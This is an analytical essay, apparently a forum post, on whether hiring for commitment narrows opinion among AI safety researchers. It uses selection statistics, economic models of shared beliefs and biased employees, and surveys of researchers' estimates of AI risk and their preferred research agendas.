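Suppose commitment varies among applicants as height does, following a bell-shaped curve called a *normal distribution*. The usual measure of its spread is the *standard deviation*, roughly how far a typical person is from the average. The variance is the standard deviation squared. If we measure commitment in standard deviations from the applicants' average, its average is 0 and its variance is 1.

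An employer then admits only people above a cutoff, a. *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of William Greene's econometrics textbook, gives the average and variance of those who get in:

average = λ

variance = 1 − λ(λ − a)

Here λ is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share of applicants above it. With a cutoff one standard deviation above the average, 15.87% of applicants pass and the curve's height is 0.242, so λ is 1.525 and the recruits' average is that many standard deviations above the applicants'. The recruits' variance is 1 − 1.525 × 0.525, or 0.20, a fifth of the applicants'. Even a mild test causes most of this narrowing. Admitting the more committed half of applicants cuts the variance to 0.36, and admitting only the top 2% cuts it to 0.11.

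Anyone who overlooks the cutoff for entering a group will misjudge the people outside it. Greene's chapter uses a 1987 newspaper report that the typical "upper affluent" American household made $142,000 a year. The survey covered only households with at least $100,000, about 2% of the total. From those three numbers and an assumption about the shape of the income distribution, the chapter estimates an average of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. In principle, outsiders could use the opinions of a safety organization's staff to estimate those of a wider population in the same way, but they would first have to know how strict the organization's test was.

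### What happens to a second belief

Now take another trait, such as how promising a person finds mechanistic interpretability. Its *correlation* with commitment, r, is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. If the employer tests only for commitment, with the same cutoff, the recruits' average on the second trait rises by 1.53r and its variance falls to

1 − 0.80r²

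| Correlation with commitment (r) | Recruits' average on the second trait | Recruits' variance | Recruits who would be in the lowest 16% of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 0.49 | Under 0.1% |

The correlation is squared because r² is the share of the second trait's variance that commitment accounts for, and screening for commitment does not reduce the rest. At r = 0.5, an employer who hired people of identical commitment would still have three-quarters of the original variance in their opinions of interpretability. If commitment to the mission is this weakly correlated with views on the research agenda, screening for it cannot by itself make researchers agree on an agenda.

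The last column is less reassuring because selection also shifts the average view, and people at the end it moves away from become scarce much faster than the variance falls. At r = 0.5, the most sceptical sixth of applicants supply only 2.4% of recruits. A staff of forty would include about one such sceptic, compared with six if forty people were drawn at random. On these numbers, a mission test could remove most of the strong dissenters whom Cremer thinks a group needs, while leaving plenty of ordinary disagreement.

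Nobody seems to have measured r among applicants to safety organizations. Measuring it among staff would underestimate it, because people who have all passed the same test differ little in commitment. If r were 0.5 among applicants, it would be only 0.25 among those who passed the cutoff used here.

The formulas also assume that beliefs follow a bell curve, which they may not. Suppose eight of ten applicants put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, one at 20% and one at 90%. The variance of their estimates is 712 squared percentage points. If an employer hires the two most worried, the variance rises to 1,225. Selection has made the group more worried and also more divided, because it removed the eight applicants who agreed with one another.

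The formulas fit research agendas even less well, because an agenda is usually a choice among several kinds of work, not a position on a scale. Employers also often recruit for an agenda directly. Regardless of what a laboratory asks applicants about sacrifice, if it advertises for interpretability researchers, it will get people who believe in interpretability.

### A noisy interview

Interviewers cannot observe commitment directly. Let q be the correlation between applicants' scores and their real commitment. If an employer hires the top 16% of scorers, the variance of commitment among recruits falls only to 1 − 0.80q² times the variance among applicants. If q is 0.5, this is 80% of the applicants' variance, and the recruits' average commitment is 0.76 standard deviations above the applicants' average, half the increase a perfect test would produce.

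The effect on a second belief is weaker still. If the interviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the second belief, that belief's correlation with the score is r times q. When both are 0.5, the correlation is 0.25 and that belief's variance falls only to 0.95. Coaching that helps uncommitted applicants pass lowers q, so selection narrows opinion less and also protects the mission less.

The condition about mistakes fails if interviewers reward the package of views that the ConcernedEAs describe. Suppose interview scores correlate at 0.8 with a liking for numerical estimates of risk, because people who talk that way sound committed to the interviewer. The variance of that trait then falls to 0.49, even if the interview measures commitment badly.

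### Uniform organizations in a varied field

All of this concerns one employer's recruits, and the effect on the field depends on where the other applicants go. Suppose one organization takes the more committed half of all applicants and a second takes the other half. The variance in commitment within each is 0.36. Their averages are 0.80 above and 0.80 below the overall average, which adds 0.64, so the field's total variance is still 1. If the second organization did not exist and the less committed half gave up on the field, the field's variance would be 0.36.

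Opinions about research can behave in the same way. Say that nine researchers rate the promise of interpretability from 1 to 9, no two of them alike, and work in three laboratories:

| Laboratory | Ratings | Average | Variance within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Centre | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.67 |
| South | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.67 |

A visitor to any one of the three laboratories would find close agreement. But the variance between the laboratories' averages is 6, out of a total of 6.67, so nine-tenths of the field's disagreement is between laboratories. A donor who wanted to hear the case against interpretability could hear it at North.

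Now suppose the donors who fund all three start to require a rating of at least 4. North closes and its staff leave for other work. The variance between averages drops to 2.25 and the total to 2.92, so the field has lost more than half of its variety. Nothing has changed inside Centre or South, so detecting this loss would require a survey of the whole field and, if possible, of people who have left it.

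### How firms come to share beliefs without trying

*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) models how people in a firm can come to think alike even if their employer doesn't set out to hire people who agree with it. The shared beliefs arise as a side effect of managers and workers each trying to do well.

People in the model have *differing priors*, meaning they disagree about the best course of action before they see any evidence. Since the disagreement does not come from differences in information, they cannot end it by sharing what they know. The manager therefore prefers employees who can be trusted to "do the right thing" as she sees it.

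A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strong this preference can be. Exactly one of two approaches, A and B, will work, and the manager is 80% sure it is A. She therefore expects an employee who acts on a belief in A to succeed 80% of the time and one who acts on a belief in B to succeed 20% of the time, a difference of 60 percentage points. The difference would be 90 points if she were 95% sure and only 10 if she were 55% sure, which is why Van den Steen predicts more agreement where the manager holds strong beliefs.

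Workers sort themselves for the same reason. Someone who is 80% sure of approach B expects a project run on approach A to fail, and would rather join a firm that uses B, especially if her pay or satisfaction depends on success. She may care about the outcome as much as the people she avoids do. Unlike Besley and Ghatak's workers, who sort by what they value, these workers sort by what they think is true, so the staff of organizations with the same aim could still end up with different opinions.

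After that the employees learn together. One colleague might put the chance that A is right at 20% and another at 80%. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if A is right. By Bayes' rule, the doubter moves to 50% and the believer to 94%. A second such result takes them to 80% and 98%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to about 18. But the manager decides what they try, so the evidence they share is mostly about the approach she already favoured.

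Van den Steen predicts that beliefs will be most alike in older and more successful firms, in firms where employees make important decisions, and among a firm's more important employees. A shared outlook can also survive turnover, since the people who hold it choose their replacements. In the 2005 version of the paper, Van den Steen added that early recruits' beliefs affect what the firm becomes, so managers should be choosier about them than about later recruits.

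The effect of a firm's size on screening is harder to predict. A manager who needs five hundred people from a thousand applicants can't insist on close agreement the way one who needs five can, so fast growth ought to loosen the screening. But big firms also tend to be successful, and success tightens it.

Research laboratories fit several of these conditions. Their staff choose which questions to pursue and how to read ambiguous results, and a manager cannot easily overrule so many small choices. The ConcernedEAs ask organizations to prefer outside experts for mid-level and senior research jobs, but if Van den Steen's prediction about important employees is right, employers will be least willing to do so for those jobs.

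Anthropic hired Vendrov despite his disagreement with a co-founder, at a time when, according to the model, the company should have been most selective. This counts against the prediction about early recruits, but it is weak evidence because it is only one hire.

Van den Steen also warns that the link people often see between a strong culture and good performance may exist because performance strengthens culture. Success gives everybody the same reason to think the firm's approach works, so they come to agree. This weakens Ben's analogy with startups in *Field-Building and Deep Models*. If people at successful startups share the founders' models, that may be partly because the startups succeeded.

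Outsiders will tend to think that firms give up too much skill or money to hire people who agree with the manager. In the example above, the manager would give up a good deal of either because she thinks hiring a believer in A adds 60 points to the chance of success. An outsider who is only 60% sure of A thinks it adds 20 points, so to them she gives up too much. Outsiders who are surer of A than she is will think she gives up too little, but on average outsiders are less sure, because the firm was built around her opinion. She is still acting sensibly on her own belief, and she may turn out to be right.

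In alignment research, the relevant outsider might be a donor or the public, who care whether the problem is solved but not which director's approach solves it. They would want some laboratories to bet on B.

The model's account of learning may not apply well to alignment research. In the model, learning produces agreement quickly only when results are clear, and in this field they seldom are. If each finding were only 1.1 times as likely under A as under B, two findings would move the colleagues' confidence in A from 20% and 80% to about 23% and 83%, leaving the gap about as wide as before. Agreement in such a laboratory would have to come mainly from hiring and self-sorting, or from something outside the model, such as deference. Unlike in ordinary business, the best approach in research may be one nobody has yet proposed. A manager who knows this has a reason to hire people who will not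 do what she thinks is right.

Some apparent agreement may not reflect shared belief. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, found that members of an organization can come to enforce norms that go against their own beliefs and values, and that such norms are more likely in attractive organizations. A company that offers interesting work and valuable shares is attractive by most standards, so outsiders should be careful about inferring its employees' private opinions from how they talk about the mission.

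### When a biased employee works harder

Van den Steen's manager wants people who see things as she does. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that an employer can do better with employees whose preferences differ from its own, because a suitable bias makes them work harder.

In the model, an official decides whether a client should receive some benefit. Careful work makes the decision more accurate, but her employer cannot see how carefully she works. An official who is friendly to clients will work carefully if they gain from accurate decisions, and one who is hostile to them will work carefully if they gain from sloppy ones.

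Prendergast's working version (2004) states the condition exactly. Let β₁ be what a deserving client gains from getting the benefit instead of being refused, and β₀ what an undeserving client gains from being refused instead of getting it. The second number is negative if undeserving clients want the benefit anyway. Let ρ₁ be the chance that someone later corrects a wrongful refusal, and ρ₀ the chance that someone corrects a wrongful award. The employer should want a friendly official if

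β₁(1 − ρ₁) + β₀(1 − ρ₀) > 0

and a hostile one if the sum is below zero.

Patients who don't need heart surgery don't want it, so both terms are positive and the hospital should employ doctors who care about patients. But guilty and innocent drivers both want to escape a traffic fine. Say that escaping is worth 5 to either, so that β₁ is 5 and β₀ is −5. If wrongful fines and wrongful escapes were equally likely to be corrected, the sum would be zero and the officer's sympathies would not matter. But innocent drivers complain about their fines, while guilty ones who got away keep quiet. If half of wrongful fines are reversed but only a tenth of wrongful escapes are, the sum is 5 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.9, or −2, and the police should want officers who are suspicious of drivers.

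Prendergast finds some support for the theory in older studies of public employees. In a 1964 survey of social workers, 83% regarded service to clients as an important goal and 9% mentioned an obligation to taxpayers. Researchers who spent time with police officers described them as cynical and suspicious. These differences fit the theory, but Prendergast concedes that the jobs may have made people that way.

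The same reasoning could apply to staff who test an AI model before release. A product team that wants to launch will protest a false alarm, but nobody protests a missed danger, at least until it causes harm. If the team would like to launch whether or not the model is dangerous, testers who are inclined to distrust it will look hardest for problems, so an employer has reason to prefer unusually worried people for that job. This supports a kind of mission screening, but only for certain roles. It is also a reason to doubt casebash's suggestion that evaluation groups should include people who are less worried, though casebash was concerned with balance, while Prendergast's argument is about effort.

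The officials in Prendergast's model may investigate out of ill will, but their bias does little harm because they must hand over whatever they find and cannot slant it. A tester writing up an ambiguous experiment has far more room to slant the result. The more a judgment depends on interpretation, the more distortion an employer must accept in exchange for the extra effort of biased staff, and alignment research involves a lot of interpretation.

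Self-selection doesn't reliably bring in people with the right bias either. Prendergast assumes that people care what happens to clients whether or not they hold the job themselves. A welfare office that wants strict officials will then attract strict people, who enjoy doing the job well, and also very generous people, who want to approve as many claims as they can. The generous ones accept a higher risk of dismissal for the chance to thwart the policy. People with moderate opinions get little satisfaction from enforcing the policy or thwarting it, so they look for work elsewhere. If the office raises the wage far enough, everyone applies and the staff become a random sample.

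In Prendergast's model, unattractive jobs don't produce uniform staff, because modest pay discourages people with moderate views and leaves those at both extremes. A government office that licensed AI models could draw both people who want to stop most of them and people who want to approve them with little scrutiny. The second group would have a strong incentive to sound like the first in interviews.

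How often this happens depends on whether people judge a job by the difference they would make in it. Taken literally, the model implies that pacifists should be drawn to the army in wartime, since a pacifist soldier would kill fewer people than whoever took his place. Prendergast admits that most pacifists would disagree, because they object to taking part. A researcher who thinks nobody should build frontier models may refuse for the same reason to work for a company that builds them, or she may join hoping to change it. Effective altruists often ask what would happen if someone else took the job, so some of them may behave more like the people in the model than most applicants would.

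### An adviser with a different opinion

In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) separate opinions from aims, which Prendergast's model does not do. In their model, a decision maker and her adviser want the same thing but disagree about the facts. The adviser can work to find evidence and then show it to her or keep it to himself, but he cannot fake it.

An adviser who thinks a decision-maker is mistaken has more reason to look for evidence than a like-minded adviser does, because he expects it to change her mind. He also works harder to find something because she treats his silence as a sign against his opinion, knowing that he might have found contrary evidence and hidden it. The drawback is that he does sometimes hide what he finds.

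Che and Kartik show that when an adviser's opinion differs only slightly from the decision maker's, the loss from evidence the adviser hides is negligible compared with the gain from the adviser's extra effort. A decision maker with a wide choice of advisers should therefore prefer one who disagrees with her slightly to one who agrees completely. This supports the commenter who told the ConcernedEAs that an organization could insist on a shared aim and leave opinions open. It gives less support to someone with a radical objection, since an adviser who disagrees widely has more to hide.

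Che and Kartik assume that the decision maker can judge objectively what a piece of evidence means, but alignment researchers often dispute what an experiment has shown, which weakens their argument here. The gain from hiring an adviser who disagrees also disappears if the decision maker hands the decision to the adviser, who then has nobody to persuade. A laboratory director who listens to her staff and then sets the agenda benefits from employing people who think she is somewhat wrong. If she instead lets researchers choose their own projects, she loses that benefit, and Van den Steen's reason for hiring people who agree with her is strongest.

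## How much alignment researchers disagree about risk

In February 2026, people in AI safety gave widely differing estimates of the danger. Their estimates would have been closer together if hiring had made them think alike about it. The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on AI safety and other existential risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to publication ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

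The standard deviation of the attendees' answers was 24 percentage points, compared with about 29 if they had picked numbers at random between 0 and 100. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

Some of this spread comes from the question's wording, because two people who expected the same future could have interpreted it differently and given different numbers. The question did not mention AI, so an attendee who worried about nuclear war could count that too. The term "disempowerment" was even vaguer. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and thought this might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

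Attendees agreed more closely about dates. The organizers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and asked when there would be a 50% chance that it existed. The median answer was 2033, the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. In early 2026, 2031 was five years away and 2036 was ten, so even within the middle half, some leaders thought they had twice as long as others did.

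People who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk was higher, but the correlation between expected date and estimated risk was only −0.25. Differences in expected dates therefore account for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates.

The organizers also asked which problems should get more effort, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, and the average score was +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that most alignment research aims to prevent, averaged −0.14, though attendees who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more work on it. When 58 attendees each picked up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. That may be partly because the respondents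 were leaders of the wider field, not only alignment researchers.

### Whom the summit invited

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that the organizers had chosen attendees partly because they shared ideas common in a few offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The organizers then gave them memos by prominent people in that circle. Several memos urged more attention to the risk of humans using AI to seize power, and the organizers polled the attendees on the same subject. Kulveit thought that reporting the result as the opinion of the field's leaders mostly gave more attention to views that were already widely heard. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

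An organizer replied that an event about existential risk will naturally invite people who worry about it. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any. Another commenter thought the organizer's reply missed the point, because several other groups also worry about existential risk: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about half of these five groups had decent representation at the summit.

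Kulveit's objection weakens the evidence of shared priorities much more than the evidence of disagreement about risk. If the organizers invited mainly like-minded people and the answers still ranged from 5% to 95%, inviting a broader group would probably not have produced closer agreement. He also gave a reason to distrust the low score for misaligned AI. Someone who assumed a fixed budget had to vote for cutting something, while someone who assumed a growing budget could vote for everything.

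### Differences between employers

Unlike the summit's results, an older survey separates respondents by employer. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted.

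| Employer named | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Any other organization | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI alone | Some of those 22 | 21% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |

If the published figures are exact, all five MIRI respondents put the risk at 60% or more. Their mean answer was 80%, so the five answers add up to 400. The middle answer was 70 and the top two add up to at most 200, so the lowest two add up to at least 130. Neither of those can be above 70, so each must be at least 60.

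Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, even though one group had only five people. If opinions in both groups had a standard deviation of 24 points, as at the summit, random groups of five and 22 would typically differ by about 12 points, and these differed by 52. A bigger concern is that the most worried of the 17 people Bensinger wrote to at MIRI may have been the readiest to reply. He also pointed out that respondents may have known that he put a high probability on AI risk.

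The survey suggests agreement within MIRI and disagreement between organizations, but it cannot show that MIRI's hiring caused this pattern. People who already thought alignment was very hard had an obvious reason to want to work there, and colleagues could have persuaded others after they joined. Some MIRI researchers had said they wanted recruits who disagreed with them, so much of any selection may have come from applicants' own choices.

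Bensinger had expected more agreement. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organizations would assign more than a 10% chance that failing to solve technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave more than 10%. He thought that opinion had probably shifted since 2017 and that his prediction had been too confident.

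Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had surveyed a similar population in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23% and the median was 10%, well below Bensinger's figures of 40% and 30%. The 2020 question also covered misuse of AI, which should if anything have raised the estimates.

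Bensinger's survey had more people from MIRI, but that explains only part of the difference. Without the five who named MIRI, his mean falls from 40% to 35%. The form of the question may have mattered too. Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer look normal, whereas Bensinger asked for a number. The question format or the mix of respondents can therefore shift results by as much as the effect that someone studying recruitment might hope to detect.

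Social pressure may also have affected the answers. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% where they expected many reputable effective altruists to answer only 10%. They answered honestly anyway, but others may have moved their numbers towards what they thought their peers believed. If so, respondents privately disagreed more than the surveys show.

### Which catastrophe they expect

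Two researchers with the same risk estimate may fear quite different events. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of five explanations:

- A single AI system with hostile goals had quickly taken over the world.
- Several AI systems had learned to seek influence and eventually taken it from humans.
- AI systems had pursued goals that are easy to measure, not those people care about, until humans lost some of their influence for good.
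- AI had made a war between humans far worse.
- Somebody had misused AI on purpose.

The median estimate for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. At least one respondent gave 70% or more to each scenario, while 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. Most were unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

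Many recruits had encountered the first scenario in *Superintelligence*, but 69% of respondents said they now found it less likely than in their first year of working on AI safety or governance. Evidently, many researchers revise the views they arrived with. They may have shifted in the same direction, however, so their opinions did not necessarily become more varied.

Euan McLean reports similar results in *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, failing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different.

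McLean also asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, and found no consensus. Some interviewees said it had fuelled a race by helping the leading AI companies, while others criticised its calls for a pause in development, which they considered unhelpful. Several complaints were similar to Cremer's, including that the movement was too insular and had too little independent thought. McLean concluded that the field was more split than an outsider might think.

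He looked for people with diverse opinions, which would exaggerate the disagreement, but nobody from MIRI was available, which would understate it. All 17 people in his sample already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. He did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other eight cannot be counted as either accepting or rejecting the takeover story.

### AI researchers in general

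Everyone in these surveys had chosen to work on AI risk or a closely related problem. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from the main AI conferences and journals, most of whom had not chosen to work on these problems. The table shows their answers alongside those from the other surveys.

| Who answered | When | What they gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
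| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| 75 AI safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | An existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| 44 people working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers want | 30% | 40% |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

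At least half of the AI researchers answered 5% or less, but nobody at the summit answered below 5%. The lack of lower answers at the summit is the clearest sign of selection in these surveys. In a forecasting tournament on existential risk, one in twenty of the subject experts and skilled forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at less than one in a million, not counting seven people who said it was zero. Another one in twenty put it above 37%.

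The summit's attendees therefore varied widely in percentage points but not in ratios, since their highest answer was 19 times their lowest, while the tournament's high answers were hundreds of thousands of times its low ones. The difference between one in a million and 5% matters to someone deciding whether the problem is worth a career, and the difference between 10% and 80% matters to someone choosing between more research and a halt to development. People who would have answered one in a million seem to be absent from the field's leadership, as one would expect even if no employer had ever asked about values.

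People can self-select by belief even when the commitment is much smaller than taking a job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40–60% bracket. The people who chose to attend thus gave higher estimates than the summit's leaders. The organizers had altered the question slightly, and AI had advanced a lot in the two years since the earlier survey, but neither change seems likely to explain a tenfold difference in the median.

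Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with other AI experts directly. The questionnaire went to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded, most of them academics who work on machine learning. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

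Safety researchers differed from academics and people in industry much more on whether the risks are overstated than on whether researchers should be concerned. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 4.71 on whether researchers should be concerned, against 3.95 for academics and 3.71 for people in industry. On whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 and 3.57. But the survey probably included only seven safety researchers, since all nine averages that Field reports for them are multiples of one seventh. Most of them had also come through the same Cambridge fellowship, which funded the survey.

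Field found that opinions about AI tend to cluster into two views. People who see AI as a controllable tool are more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. People who see it as an agent that may escape control tend to disagree, and to know more of the safety literature. An employer that selected for concern would therefore also get some of the other beliefs. But the links may be weak. Thinking the risks overstated had a correlation of only −0.23 with knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. With a correlation of that size, if an employer hired the most concerned 16% of applicants, the variance in the second trait among those hired would still be 96% of the variance among all applicants.

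### When nobody mentions extinction

A survey that asks for the probability of extinction sets the topic in advance. To try to avoid this, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used an open question. In summer 2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) were each named more often.

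These figures do not contradict the 2023 survey. A researcher who thinks AI is certain to spread false news and has a 5% chance of causing extinction might well write about false news, so the open question cannot show how many researchers take extinction seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that questions about probability have the opposite fault, because researchers must answer them as forecasters and cannot express other ways of thinking about risk.

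That criticism bears on Cremer's worry about unexamined assumptions, because the 90-point range of answers at the summit doesn't show whether any attendee doubted that they were asked the right question. Asking researchers an open question about what worries them most would test this better. If nearly every alignment researcher wrote about losing control of AI while other AI researchers wrote about fifty different things, alignment researchers would seem to share the same focus, even if their probability estimates varied widely.

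The type of employer made little difference to who named existential risk. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* puts the proportion at about 3% in both universities and industry. Researchers' expectations of the technology mattered more. About 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. But "industry" covers thousands of firms that do not screen anyone for views on AI, so comparing it with universities cannot rule out a strong effect at a few organizations like MIRI.

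### Why the surveys cannot measure narrowing

To find out whether hiring had narrowed opinion, a researcher would have to ask the same question, at the same time, of people who joined the field and people who might have joined but didn't. None of these surveys made that comparison. Their questions also differ in what counts as a catastrophe, whether AI must be the cause, and whether there is a deadline. Such details can change the answers a lot. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50%, then added that on a narrower reading of the same question the answer would be more like 15%.

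The surveys also differ in whether they measure the opinions people reach through their own reasoning or their final opinions after considering what others think. McLean asked for the former. A commenter on Bensinger's survey suspected that final opinions would be closer together, because people adjust towards those they respect. If so, a community whose members deferred to one another could look uniform in a survey of final opinions and divided in a survey of independent ones, without anyone changing their mind.

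Comparing standard deviations could mislead even if the questions were identical, as the earlier example of ten applicants showed. A better method would be to count how many people hold each opinion and check which opinions are common among applicants but rare among recruits.

There is hardly any evidence about how concern about AI risk varies with time at an employer. The closest is a remark by Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports him as saying that more senior employees of AI developers were generally more concerned. Senior staff may have joined when employers attracted fewer people who wanted money, or learned something worrying on the job. Employers may also promote people who share their leaders' fears. Marks was giving his impression, and no available survey breaks down views by seniority.

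### What they agree on

In September 2026 the debate about extinction reached the general public, and several well-known researchers stated their estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. These similar figures are weak evidence that researchers at rival laboratories agree, because "more than 10%" is compatible with nearly any opinion in the field. At least three-quarters of the summit's respondents also gave a number above 10%, though they were answering a broader question. Axios adds that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for being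 very unsure.

These researchers clearly share the belief that the risk is large enough to deserve serious work. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, two companies with very different reputations for screening. Many AI researchers outside the safety field hold a similar opinion. Most of Field's respondents wanted their colleagues to be concerned, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Because the belief is so common, the hiring practices of safety organizations are not needed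 to explain it.

Researchers agree much less about whether the problem is tractable. In memos for the 2026 summit, some attendees wrote that alignment may well be solvable and that developers had already dealt with many of the warning signs in current models. Others thought that current models were seriously misaligned and that the same faults would be disastrous in more capable ones. Attendees also disagreed about whether getting AI systems to do alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers do not think the field is on track to solve the problem, but this finding doesn't show whether they blame too little effort, the wrong methods or the difficulty of the task.

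Alignment researchers seem to think their own efforts help. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that effective altruists, longtermists and others with similar ideas put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. Their mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 23% to 32%. One would expect this if jobs that demand sacrifice select for hope about the work as well as fear of AI, although people who had already spent years on the work also had a motive to believe it mattered.

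## Whether research agendas are concentrated and whether hiring explains it

Alignment researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, but much of their work falls into a few categories. Interpretability and *evaluations*, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do, make up a large share. Mathematical theory, once the field's core, makes up very little. Hiring that emphasizes the mission could have caused this concentration, but so could donors, mentors, access to models, or some work showing results sooner.

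### What researchers say they favour

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company with its own alignment programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, a web forum where many people in the field publish. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability. Attempts to train better behaviour into current models ranked next, then plans to have AI systems solve alignment. Theory, including work on provably safe designs, ranked last.

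Respondents generally doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. This doubt is compatible with their preferences, since a researcher may think interpretability is the best use of her skills and still wish others would try something different.

Most respondents were under 30, and 84% were men. About 55% described themselves as progressive to some degree, and only four people as conservative. The shortage of women does not have to come from a test of commitment, since about 80% of software engineers are also men.

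The sample may lean towards newcomers. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, and 63 of the 93 donations went to AI Safety Camp and MATS, two programmes that train people entering the field. A reader of the results also suspected that busy senior people had not answered. The company replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their alignment work, and 18% said they helped to lead an organization.

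The survey also included personality tests, and AE Studio found that people's scores predicted their opinions about alignment better than chance. For example, respondents who cared less about distant rewards were somewhat keener on theory, with a correlation of 0.19. An employer that favoured patient people could therefore unintentionally hire fewer people who are keen on theory, though the effect would be small because the correlation is so weak.

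### What they believe about one another

AE Studio asked respondents for their own opinions and then asked them to guess the community's opinions. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They predicted that the community would see advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research as incompatible, but most respondents rejected that idea. They also overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much others valued high intelligence over qualities such as diligence and working well with people.

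Mistakes like these can arise when some people talk more than others. If three of ten researchers expect AGI soon, and each mentions the subject three times as often as each of the other seven, those three will make nine of every sixteen remarks about it. A newcomer may then conclude that most of the office expects AGI soon.

A field can therefore look more uniform to its members than it is, and this can affect who joins. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 may not apply to an organization because she assumes everyone there expects it by 2029, even if most of the staff agree with her. If she does apply, interviewers who make the same mistake may mark her down for disagreeing with a consensus that does not exist.

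But the mistakes may be smaller than they appear, because respondents were guessing about the whole community and AE Studio checked their guesses against the answers of the people who took the survey. If senior researchers expected AGI sooner and did not respond, some of the guesses were right.

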